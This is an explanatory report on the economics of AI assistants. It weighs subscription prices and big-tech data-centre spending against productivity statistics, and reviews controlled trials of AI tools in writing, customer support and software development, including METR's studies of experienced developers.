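# AI Assistants: Measured Productivity Gains, Prices to Users and the Scale of Data-Centre Investment

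## The question and the measures used to answer it

An AI assistant is a chatbot, writing aid, coding tool or software agent that runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which all have free versions. People use them at work and at home to draft letters, summarise documents, write software and look things up. The models run in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips.

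A standard subscription to an AI assistant costs about $20 a month in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) and Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan?*. Chang (2026) reported in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are on course to invest more than $720 billion in long-lived assets in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that US output per hour of work grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

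These three numbers measure quite different things, so it takes some care to see which of them bear on each other. They look hard to reconcile because one might expect a tool that justified such spending to cost more than a couple of cinema tickets a month, or at least to have moved the national figures well away from their long-run average.

### Three comparisons

Arguments about the economics of AI tend to mix up three comparisons. The first is between work with an assistant and the same work without it, which shows how much better off the assistant makes people. The second is between that benefit and the price, which shows who keeps the gain. The third is between what suppliers earn and what they have invested.

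A hypothetical claims adjuster at an insurance company earns $40 an hour. Each month, an assistant saves her four hours, worth $160. She pays $20 for it, and the supplier spends $25 on chips, electricity and staff to serve her.

Compared with having no AI, the adjuster gains $160 a month before paying for the assistant. She pays $20, an eighth of that gain, and keeps the other $140, which economists call consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The supplier loses $5 a month on her, so the same product is a large help and a bargain for her but a bad business for the supplier. It still isn't a waste, because the two of them are together $135 a month better off than if the assistant did not exist.

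A small change to the example can change one result without changing the others. If the supplier raises its price to $30, it makes $5 a month instead of losing $5, while she still keeps $130 and her work is unchanged. Whether the supplier can charge $30 depends on what rivals charge, so even a very large benefit does not guarantee a price that covers costs. If the supplier instead cuts the cost of serving her to $12, it makes $8 at the old price and nothing changes for her.

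Now suppose the assistant saves her only fifteen minutes a month, worth $10, while her employer still pays $20 and the supplier's cost is $12. The supplier makes $8 and the employer loses $10, so together they are $2 worse off. Strong sales are therefore weak evidence that a tool makes anyone more productive, at least until buyers have had time to find out how much it helps.

The $160 is also based on the assumption that an hour saved is worth an hour's pay. If the adjuster uses the four hours to process extra claims, her employer gets most of the gain. If she goes home early, she gets it. If she spends the time polishing reports that nobody reads closely, it is not clear that anyone benefits.

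### Time, output and efficiency

Task speedup is the reduction in the time a given task takes when AI is used. Say the adjuster spends 16 of her 160 monthly hours writing reports, and the assistant cuts an hour-long report to 45 minutes. That is a task speedup of 25%, and it accounts for the four hours. It is also only 2.5% of her working month. (Some researchers would describe the same change as a 33% increase in reports per hour. Both figures are correct, and readers who compare studies without checking which one they have in front of them will go wrong.)

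The value gain is the increase in the worth of all the work she delivers. It may be smaller than the speedup if the quicker reports contain mistakes that a colleague has to fix, or larger if she can now take on complicated claims that she used to pass to an outside specialist.

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. For the whole economy, the Bureau of Labor Statistics divides an index of inflation-adjusted output by an index of the hours of all workers, including business owners and unpaid family members. If the adjuster finishes her usual month's work in 156 hours instead of 160 and her employer records 156, her labour productivity rises by about 2.6%. If she stays at her desk for the remaining four hours and produces nothing more, her productivity does not rise, even if her month was more pleasant.

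Effects of this size are difficult to see in national statistics. If one worker in ten, with average pay and output, made the same 2.6% gain, national output per hour would rise by about a quarter of one percent. The bureau first put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.6%, then revised it to 4.9%. That revision raised estimated output per hour for the quarter by about 0.3%, slightly more than the effect in the example. Lucia Mutikani of Reuters, in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026), describes the quarterly figures as volatile, which is a good reason to prefer growth measured over a year or longer.

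Total factor productivity is a stricter measure. It is the output growth left over after growth in both labour and capital has been accounted for. In 2025 labour productivity in US private business outside farming rose by 2.2%, but total factor productivity rose by only 0.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Of the rest, about 0.9 points came from workers having more equipment, software and other capital per hour, and 0.4 from changes in the make-up of the workforce, such as its age and education. (The parts fall slightly short of the total because of rounding.)

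The distinction matters because data centres are capital. A country that installs many more servers can raise its output per hour without getting any better at using them. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, capital spending, including spending on AI, supported labour productivity in 2025 while growth in total factor productivity slowed. The bureau's breakdown supports that reading only weakly, because the contribution of capital per hour also fell, from 1.1 points in 2024 to 0.9 in 2025.

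Total factor productivity does not isolate the effect of AI either, because it is a residual that also includes the effects of other new technology, economies of scale, and the movement of workers and money from weaker firms to stronger ones.

### Separating the effect of AI from everything else

If 300 of the 1,000 adjusters at the insurance company start using the assistant and settle 10% more claims than the other 700, the assistant may have caused none of the difference. Quick and curious workers tend to try new tools early, so these 300 may well have been 10% ahead before they started. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out.

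A randomised trial deals with the problem by assigning AI to people or tasks at random. The company gives the assistant to 500 adjusters chosen by lot and withholds it from the other 500. Talent, experience and enthusiasm are then spread roughly evenly across the two groups, so a difference too large to be luck can be attributed to the assistant.

Randomisation isolates the assistant's effect only for the people and tasks that enter the trial. If the company asks for volunteers and randomly gives the assistant to some of them, it learns the effect on volunteers. Similarly, if adjusters choose which claims to submit, they may hold back the awkward ones, and the average speedup will then apply only to the easier claims.

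Luck can also affect the size of the measured gap, so a result needs a confidence interval, which is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the study's data. A trial might find an average time saving of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 35%. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated the interval in the same way, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true effect. With fewer participants, the same average might come with an interval from minus 5% to 45%. That result is compatible with anything from a small slowdown to a very large gain, so it shouldn't be reported as proof that the assistant works or that it doesn't.

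### From a monthly price to a data centre

The $720 billion is capital spending ("capex"), which is money spent on assets that last for years, here mainly chips, servers and data-centre buildings. Dividing it by the $240 that a subscriber pays in a year gives three billion, but that number means very little as an estimate of how many people would have to subscribe to cover the spending. The equipment will provide service for several years, while $240 buys only one, so the estimate is too high in that respect. But it also leaves out electricity, staff, the return that investors expect and whatever the companies go on to spend in 2027, all of which would raise the number of subscribers needed.

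Accountants make the two comparable with depreciation, which charges an asset's loss of value year by year over its useful life. Alphabet, Google's parent company, generally assumes a life of six years for servers and networking equipment and seven to 40 years for data centres, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of the companies' spending (Fitzgerald, 2026). A $60,000 server depreciated over six years costs $10,000 a year.

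The same method works on a larger scale. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking, and 35% to data centres. If a hypothetical $100 billion were divided in those proportions, with the servers and networking equipment lasting six years and the buildings 20, the charge would be about $12.6 billion a year for the first six years. If the equipment wore out or became obsolete after three years, its part of the charge would double, from just under $11 billion a year to just under $22 billion.

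Depreciation also lags behind spending when spending is growing fast. Alphabet reported capital spending of $91.4 billion and depreciation of $21.1 billion for 2025 in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. Each year's purchases add to the charges from earlier years, so five years of spending at $100 billion a year would bring the annual charge in the example to roughly $63 billion. A company that is rapidly expanding its data centres can therefore report good profits before most of the cost has been charged against them.

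Yearly sales should be compared with required revenue, the sales needed to cover running costs, depreciation and a stated return on the investment. If the imaginary $100 billion of equipment costs $10 billion a year to run and its owners want a 10% return, required revenue is about $33 billion a year. That is far less than $100 billion, but the owners need those sales every year.

Individual subscribers need not supply all of this money. OpenAI also sells plans to businesses, and in January 2026 it announced that it would test advertisements in its free version and its $8 plan. Other sources matter far more for Alphabet, which told investors that its new computing capacity would support model development, search, advertising and cloud customers. Search and related services brought in $63.4 billion of its $127.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the cloud business brought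 in $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet can recover the cost of a chip by using it to match advertisements to searches more closely, even if nobody pays for a chatbot.

However, not all of that revenue can be credited to AI, because Google's search business was enormous before AI assistants existed. The return on the investment is the revenue that Alphabet would not have had without it, which is much harder to establish than either total. Spending totals need similar care because they can also include other businesses. Fitzgerald attributes $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter to its cloud division, which leaves more than a third for the rest of the company, including its vast retail business.

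A ChatGPT or Claude subscriber's $20 goes to OpenAI or Anthropic, not directly to any of the four big spenders on data centres. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from those four, so part of the subscription reaches the data-centre owners as cloud revenue. Adding OpenAI's sales to Microsoft's therefore counts some of the same money twice.

### The kinds of evidence

Controlled trials, first in office work and then in software development, give the clearest evidence on whether assistants help with particular tasks. A trial could measure the 25% by timing the adjuster's reports, but it could not easily track what she did with the four hours or what happened to her employer's costs a year later.

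Surveys of workers and executives cover far more jobs, under ordinary conditions, but they collect beliefs. The adjuster might sincerely report that she saves six hours and be wrong. Company and pay records avoid that problem and can show changes in output, hours or earnings, but firms seldom assign assistants at random, so differences between users and non-users may have other causes. Economic models extend task speedups to the whole economy by estimating how many tasks AI can affect and how much those tasks are worth, so their forecasts depend on the accuracy of those estimates. National statistics cover all industries and all hours worked, so they cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in the same year.

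Subscription price lists and employers' bills show what users pay. Valuation experiments estimate the benefit by offering people money to go without an assistant for a time. The smallest sum a person would take is called their willingness to accept. For the adjuster, it should be about $140 a month if she has her own subscription and stops paying for it.

The last measure is the revenue needed for the spending to pay for itself. Calculations of this revenue combine sums that companies have disclosed with guesses about how long chips will last and how fast sales will grow, and most of the disagreement is about the guesses.

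## Controlled trials in writing, customer support and other office work

Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports one of the earliest trials of ChatGPT, run in January and February 2023. The researchers paid 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, to do two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups faced a similar inconvenience. Professionals from the same occupations then graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

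The control group spent 27 minutes on the second task. The ChatGPT group spent 11 minutes less, a 40% reduction, and its grades were 18% higher. The rise in grades equals 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary between people), enough to move an average writer ahead of about two-thirds of the unaided group. Differences this large would occur by chance alone in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

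The participants contributed rather little to the improvement. A third of the ChatGPT group handed in ChatGPT's first draft unedited, and those who did edit spent only about three minutes on average working on the text after pasting it in. When Noy and Zhang gave the graders raw ChatGPT output, it scored as well as the texts participants had edited. The 40% speedup therefore applies to tasks that a chatbot could already do more or less alone, a much narrower range than office work in general.

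Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the limits of such help in a 2023 experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants and the model GPT-4. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026) reports that when tasks were within the model's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of them, worked 25.1% faster and produced work rated 40% higher in quality. On tasks beyond its abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than colleagues without it, apparently because they trusted confident but wrong answers.

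*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the best-known evidence from a real workplace, though the evidence is older than ChatGPT. The study covers 5,172 customer-support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Of these, 1,636 used an assistant that suggested replies and relevant documents during the chat. The company introduced it mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, and it was built on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models in ChatGPT. These agents had previously solved about two problems an hour, and the assistant raised that by 0.30, a 15% gain (95% confidence interval roughly 12% to 19%).

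The company phased the assistant in as training places came up, and managers chose which agents got it first, so this was not a randomised trial. The researchers instead compared each agent's change in output with that of agents who did not have the assistant yet. Selection made a large difference to the estimated gain, which was 24% when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed only for month and location, but 15% when they also allowed for how good each agent already was and how long the agent had been in the job.

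The interval understates the doubt, because it covers only luck in the data and not the choice of method. When the researchers relied on the date at which each agent's team first got the assistant, instead of the agent's own date, the gain nearly doubled, to 0.55 problems an hour. (The company had run a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents, but the researchers had no information on its control group.)

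### Being offered AI and using it

Noy and Zhang's participants had a single task and a chatbot suited to it. An office worker with a new assistant has to find out which parts of the job it helps with, and may never try to.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half got Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and word-processing programs. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft, whose software logged how long people spent in each program but not what they wrote. About one in ten workers with a licence never used Copilot in six months, and the average worker used it in 41% of weeks. Usage varied more with employer than with anything else the researchers could observe, averaging 6% of weeks at one company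 and 75% at another.

Because some people offered AI don't use it, researchers can estimate two effects from a trial. The effect of being offered AI is the difference in outcomes between everyone who got access, including those who ignored it, and everyone who did not. The effect of using AI is the change among people who took it up because of the offer. Researchers can work out the second effect from the first, which avoids the selection effect that would return if they compared users with non-users.

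*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 customer-service agents, chosen at random from 5,940 with less than a year in the job, had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. About 18% of them never used the assistant, and the average agent used it in 29% of the day's chats.

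Customers rated the service from one to five, and access to the assistant raised the average rating by 0.042 points. On the days with ratings, access also raised the share of chats with AI help by 22.8 percentage points. If the assistant makes no difference when agents ignore it, the whole gain comes from these additional chats, and using the assistant raised their ratings by an average of 0.184 points (0.042 divided by 0.228). This assumption is reasonable here because agents who had access but never used it showed no significant change.

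The table gives both kinds of effect, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. "Using" the assistant means using it in every chat for Alibaba and in at least half of the weeks for Copilot.

| Outcome | Effect of being offered AI | Effect of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours on email (Dillon and colleagues) | −1.3 (−1.7 to −0.9) | −3.6 (−4.4 to −2.7) |
| Time to identify the customer's problem (Ni and colleagues) | −7.9% (−10.0% to −5.7%) | −27.6% (−33.8% to −20.8%) |
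| Length of chat (Ni and colleagues) | −1.1% (−2.1% to −0.1%) | −4.1% (−7.8% to −0.3%) |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 (Ni and colleagues) | +0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) |
| Chats followed by a repeat contact within three days (Ni and colleagues) | 0.0 points (−0.4 to 0.4) | 0.0 points (−1.8 to 1.8) |

The middle column is the relevant one for an employer that buys a licence for every worker, because the employer also pays for licences that go unused. The right-hand column is closer to what a regular user can expect, but it may overstate the gain. The figure of 3.6 hours assigns the whole saving on email to people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, so it is too high if lighter users also saved time. At Alibaba, agents used the assistant somewhat more often when its diagnosis was right, so making them use it in every chat might well bring smaller gains than those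 in the column.

The time savings at Alibaba were tiny. Agents took about 36 seconds on average to identify a problem, and access to the assistant cut that by roughly three seconds. It shortened the whole chat, which lasted just under eight minutes, by about five seconds. It had no measurable effect on repeat contacts. Customers came back with the same problem within three days after 38% of chats, and the confidence interval allows for a change of less than half a percentage point in either direction. Ni and colleagues point out that the company's rules on what agents may offer stayed the same throughout. The assistant therefore helped agents handle refund requests more quickly and pleasantly, but could not authorise refunds.

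This is far from the 15% at the American software company, though agents in both trials answered customers by chat. The American agents spent around 40 minutes on a chat, most of it working out what was wrong, so a good suggestion could save a lot of time. Alibaba's agents dealt with standard complaints about orders and already had a searchable library of replies. They also used the assistant in only about a fifth of all chats.

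### Who gains most

Much of the evidence supports the common summary that AI helps the least skilled most. In Noy and Zhang's trial, people who had done badly on the first writing task gained one to two grade points from ChatGPT, while those who had done well kept their grades. Among the Boston consultants, the weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%. In American customer support, the bottom fifth of agents solved 36% more problems an hour. The top fifth solved no more than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

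The reasons are fairly clear in these cases. If everyone hands in ChatGPT's draft, their grades move towards the grade that draft would get. In customer support, the supplier had given extra weight to top performers' chats when training the assistant. New agents could therefore draw on the best agents' habits, while the best agents mostly received suggestions to do what they already did. With the assistant, agents with two months in the job did as well as unaided agents with more than six months' experience.

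However, all of these people had already passed an employer's selection or finished college, so "least skilled" means the weaker members of a fairly select group. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited a broader group of 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Some had little or no education after secondary school, and others were at least halfway through a further course. Everyone used a short report with a chart and a table to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a problem in a business such as a cafeteria. A random half could consult an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

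Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less-educated group. Access to the assistant raised the less-educated group's scores by 1.24 standard deviations and the better-educated group's by 0.83, which cut the gap to 0.14. The remaining gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Less-educated people with AI scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than better-educated people without it.

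The assistant narrowed the gap between the less-educated and better-educated groups in the quality of their answers, but not in speed. It saved the less-educated group about one minute out of nearly eleven and the better-educated group a minute and a half, a difference that may be due to chance. Noy and Zhang likewise found that strong and weak writers saved about the same amount of time. At Alibaba, the assistant sped up diagnosis most for agents in the middle of the range, by 10.9%, compared with 6.4% for those at the bottom and 3.9% for those at the top.

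AI also did little to close the gap between the better-educated and less-educated groups in what they could do by themselves. Straight after the task, Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away and asked everyone what had caused the problem. People who had used AI did no worse than the others, and the less-educated group did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations). But the better-educated group was ahead again, by 0.20 standard deviations. Among people who had relied heavily on the assistant, those who spent longer on the task did far better on these questions than those who rushed. This comparison was not randomised, and people who take their time may be more conscientious.

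AI can help stronger performers more than weaker ones. In a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave some owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. According to Imas, they found no significant average effect on revenue or profit over five months. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly did 8% to 10% worse. A likely reason is that owners had to decide what to ask, judge whether the advice suited their business and then carry it out, rather than hand in a finished text. Cruces and colleagues cite a university debating competition in which stronger debaters also gained more from AI.

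Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, argue that the gains from AI depend mainly on skill in using it. In their trial, 179 students at Texas A&M University, mainly engineers, spent three days teaching themselves how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except large language models. The ChatGPT group scored 56% on the final exam and the others 48%. Neither college grades nor prior knowledge significantly predicted who gained from ChatGPT, but the ability to write precise requests and check the answers did. Beginners with that ability gained the most, and much more than beginners without it.

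The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Anand and Idan list this ability among the things that students assessed for themselves in a survey, but elsewhere write that they inferred it from behaviour, so it is hard to know what they measured. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and only nine out of the group with it, so the people who sat the exam were no longer a random split. The exam was also about language models, so being good at using one overlaps somewhat with knowing the subject.

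Beginners who got a list of topics to work through along with ChatGPT scored 45%, against 38% for beginners with ChatGPT alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

The Alibaba trial found the most striking differences by skill. Ni and colleagues sorted agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth and lowered them by 0.28 in the top fifth. Repeat contacts among the top group's customers also rose by 0.9 percentage points. Agents handle two or three chats at once, and based on the logs, top performers who used the assistant appear to have spent longer in other chats and kept their customers waiting.

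An agent can land in the bottom fifth because of one bad month and will then tend to recover without help, just as some agents at the top will slip back. Comparing agents with control agents from the same fifth should remove this problem. Yet ratings in the bottom fifth rose by a total of 0.80 points among agents with the assistant. If the assistant was responsible for 0.81, the agents without it did not recover at all, which would be surprising. Part of the pattern may therefore be an artefact of the sorting. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for the same problem in their data and found no strong sign of it.) The rise in repeat contacts is less open to this objection, because the researchers did not sort agents by it, but it is small. The "top performers" had also averaged only about four months in the job, so the result has little bearing on veterans.

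AI seems to narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers when its answers are good enough to use unchanged and someone has already chosen a task that suits it. It narrows the gap less, or even widens it, when workers must choose the problem and spot bad advice themselves. Any narrowing is also limited to people who use AI. Imas notes that outside trials, AI use is concentrated among middle- and upper-wage office workers, so it could increase inequality overall.

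### What the trials leave out

Researchers need tasks that strangers can finish quickly and that graders can mark, and these tend to be tasks that suit a chatbot. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their writing tasks did not require company-specific knowledge or great factual accuracy, and that a short prompt could describe each one completely. Two weeks after the experiment, participants who were using ChatGPT in their own jobs rated its usefulness there 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of those who were not using it said it was not useful in their work, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. Noy and Zhang expect the effects on the real economy to be somewhat smaller than those they measured.

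Employers can also bias a trial through their choice of participants. A companion report on the Copilot trial, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), notes that most companies kept their highest-priority workers out of it because participants had only a 50% chance of getting a licence. If those workers had the most to gain, the trial understates how much Copilot can help.

The trials are also short, and most of the tools are old. The Argentine experiment took people about 20 minutes, the Alibaba trial lasted four weeks and the Copilot trial six months. The typical worker in the Copilot trial had only one close colleague with a licence, so teams had little reason to change how they ran meetings or divided up work. Ni and colleagues published in November 2026, but their assistant dates from 2023. None of these trials tested a software agent that carries out a long office job from start to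 finish. Newer models can presumably do more, but comparing trials doesn't reliably show how much more. The Argentine gains in quality are around twice those Noy and Zhang found with a much older model, but the tasks, people and grading all differed.

A long trial could also detect harm that a short one misses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best support agents increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, even though the suggestions made their chats slightly worse. The supplier trains the assistant on these agents' chats, so the assistant's quality could eventually suffer, although the researchers saw no decline during the study period.

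Between 10% and 20% of Noy and Zhang's control group used ChatGPT anyway, and Cruces and colleagues suspect that 13% of theirs did too. This makes the measured effect of offering AI smaller than it would be if nobody in the control group had used it.

Quality is harder to measure than time. Noy and Zhang had three professionals grade each text, and their grades agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Cruces and colleagues used an AI model, GPT-5-mini, to mark the answers, many of which people had copied straight from another AI model. Two economics students also marked a tenth of the answers by hand, with similar results. At Alibaba, customers rated only about 15% of chats.

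Some trials measure how customers respond to the work. Ju and Aral had 2,310 people make advertisements, either with another person or with an AI, and measured how often the public clicked on them. According to Imas, working with AI raised productivity per worker by about 73% for advertising text, but pairs of humans did better on images. In field experiments by Fang and colleagues, customer-service chatbots raised online sales by 16%, while AI-written product descriptions raised them by only 2%. Sales are a closer measure of the gain in value than time saved, though a shop's extra sales may come from its rivals and add nothing to the total.

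The Copilot trial is the most informative on whether saved time turns into output. Access to the assistant cut the time workers spent on email by 77 minutes a week. As far as the researchers could detect, workers answered about as many email threads as before, spent as long in meetings and finished no more documents than the control group. About 18 of the 77 minutes had been spent outside working hours, so workers probably gained those as free time. The rest is about an hour, or 2.5% of a 40-hour week. The logs do not record the content of anyone's work, so Dillon and colleagues could not tell whether employers benefited from that hour.

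## Controlled trials with software developers

Programmers' output is easier to check than most office work because code can be tested and companies log every change a programmer submits. Even so, results from controlled trials range from programmers with AI assistants taking less than half the usual time to taking about a fifth longer.

One of the largest savings comes from an early trial on a single exercise. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022, most of them from India and Pakistan. Chance gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. (It is a different product from Microsoft 365 Copilot, though Microsoft owns both, and three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub.)

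The programmers had to write a simple web server and were timed until their program passed twelve automatic tests. Faster programmers earned more, up to $160 for finishing within half an hour. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for those without it, a reduction of 56% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). The interval is wide because only 35 people in each group finished. Nobody knows how long the others would have taken.

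*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed later trials of the same tool, Copilot, in ordinary work at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials took place in 2022 and 2023 and included 4,867 developers in all. At Microsoft and Accenture, developers were randomly chosen to get Copilot, while at the manufacturer the order in which they got it was random. The researchers counted pull requests, which are batches of finished code that a developer submits for colleagues to review.

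Developers who took up Copilot because of the offer completed 26% more pull requests a week. If they worked the same hours, they spent about 21% less time on each. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 46%. The estimated gains at individual companies were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but these are less precise, and only Microsoft's is clearly different from zero. A second trial at Accenture ended early when the company laid off 42% of the participants. Its data suggest a fall in pull requests, with a very wide margin of error, and including them lowers the combined gain to 21%.

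The sample of nearly 5,000 developers is less informative than its size suggests, because in most weeks most of them submitted no pull requests, and many did not use the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%, but by April so many people in the control group were asking for Copilot that the company ended the trial early. The two groups could be usefully compared for only about two months.

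The evidence on code quality is mixed. After developers adopted Copilot, reviewers at Microsoft approved a somewhat larger share of the code, but at Accenture the share of programs that compiled (could be turned into something a computer can run) fell by 17%.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, designed a trial to avoid two weaknesses in this work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) argues that writing a basic web server is unlike most programming and probably resembles much of the code the models were trained on. The other weakness is counting pull requests, because developers can submit more of them by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

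They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their own projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Between February and June 2025, the trial ran as follows:

1. Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours.
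2. The developer forecast how long each job would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that job.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it for the project's normal review.
5. The developer reported the total time, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

The trial randomised jobs instead of people, so each of the 16 developers did some jobs with AI and some without. Differences in talent therefore largely cancelled out, and even a trial this small could give a usable result. Fixing the list of jobs before randomising them also stopped developers from redefining a job once they knew they had AI.

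The developers finished 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues compared the average times and found that jobs took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The raw difference was larger, at 34%. Random assignment had by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, as the developers' forecasts showed, and the 19% figure adjusts for this.

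### Believed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts made less accurate forecasts, with 34 economists predicting a 39% cut and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting a 38% cut.

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it. A developer who believes that AI saved 20% must think the same job would have taken about 149 minutes without it. People can remember accurately how long they worked and still misjudge the time saved, because they never see how long the job would have taken without AI. The 16 developers' forecasts for individual jobs tracked the actual times fairly well, with correlations of around 0.6. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, which they could have mistaken for speed, but Becker and colleagues found no clear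 evidence for or against this explanation.

Developers can also underestimate how much a tool helps them. Peng and colleagues asked their freelancers how much Copilot had raised their productivity, and the average answer was 35%. If that means 35% more output per hour, it corresponds to 26% less time, which is less than half the measured saving. Because developers' errors can go in either direction, no fixed correction can convert their estimates into measured time savings.

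### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it did not help. They also knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to add, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex. AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge of how things are done that developers gain from years of working on a project.

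The screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing requests, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Checking and cleaning up its work took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution in projects like these, but left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. Developers on these projects had to fix such problems before reviewers would accept the code.

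Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by about as much as those who hadn't, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. These findings count against the common objection that the developers didn't know how to use the tools, since more than half were new to Cursor. However, Becker and colleagues stress that comparisons between subgroups are weak evidence with only 16 people. They also warn against applying the result to other settings, and think AI might well speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

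### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. By then many programmers had switched to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which edit files and run programs by themselves for minutes or hours at a time. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the outcome, using data from more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

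| METR's trials | Change in time with AI (confidence interval) | Time with AI for a job that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 119 minutes (102 to 139) |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 82 minutes (62 to 109) |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 96 minutes (85 to 109) |

A minus sign here means that tasks took less time with AI. METR calls the result for returning developers a "speedup of -18%", which sounds like a slowdown, and some secondary accounts have misread it as one. Others have reported an 18% gain as an established fact, although both intervals for the follow-up include zero. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) tries to correct that mistake.

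METR doesn't trust these numbers. More and more developers declined to join or dropped out because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were keeping some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI.

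This selection effect biases the result even though the coin flip assigns jobs fairly. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts six of them to 95 minutes each and the other four, which are laborious but routine, to 50. The total falls from 1,000 minutes to 770, a saving of 23%. But the developer is unwilling to do the routine jobs by hand and leaves all four out of the trial. The trial then covers only the other six jobs, and the measured saving is 5%. If the developer leaves out only two of the four, it is 16%.

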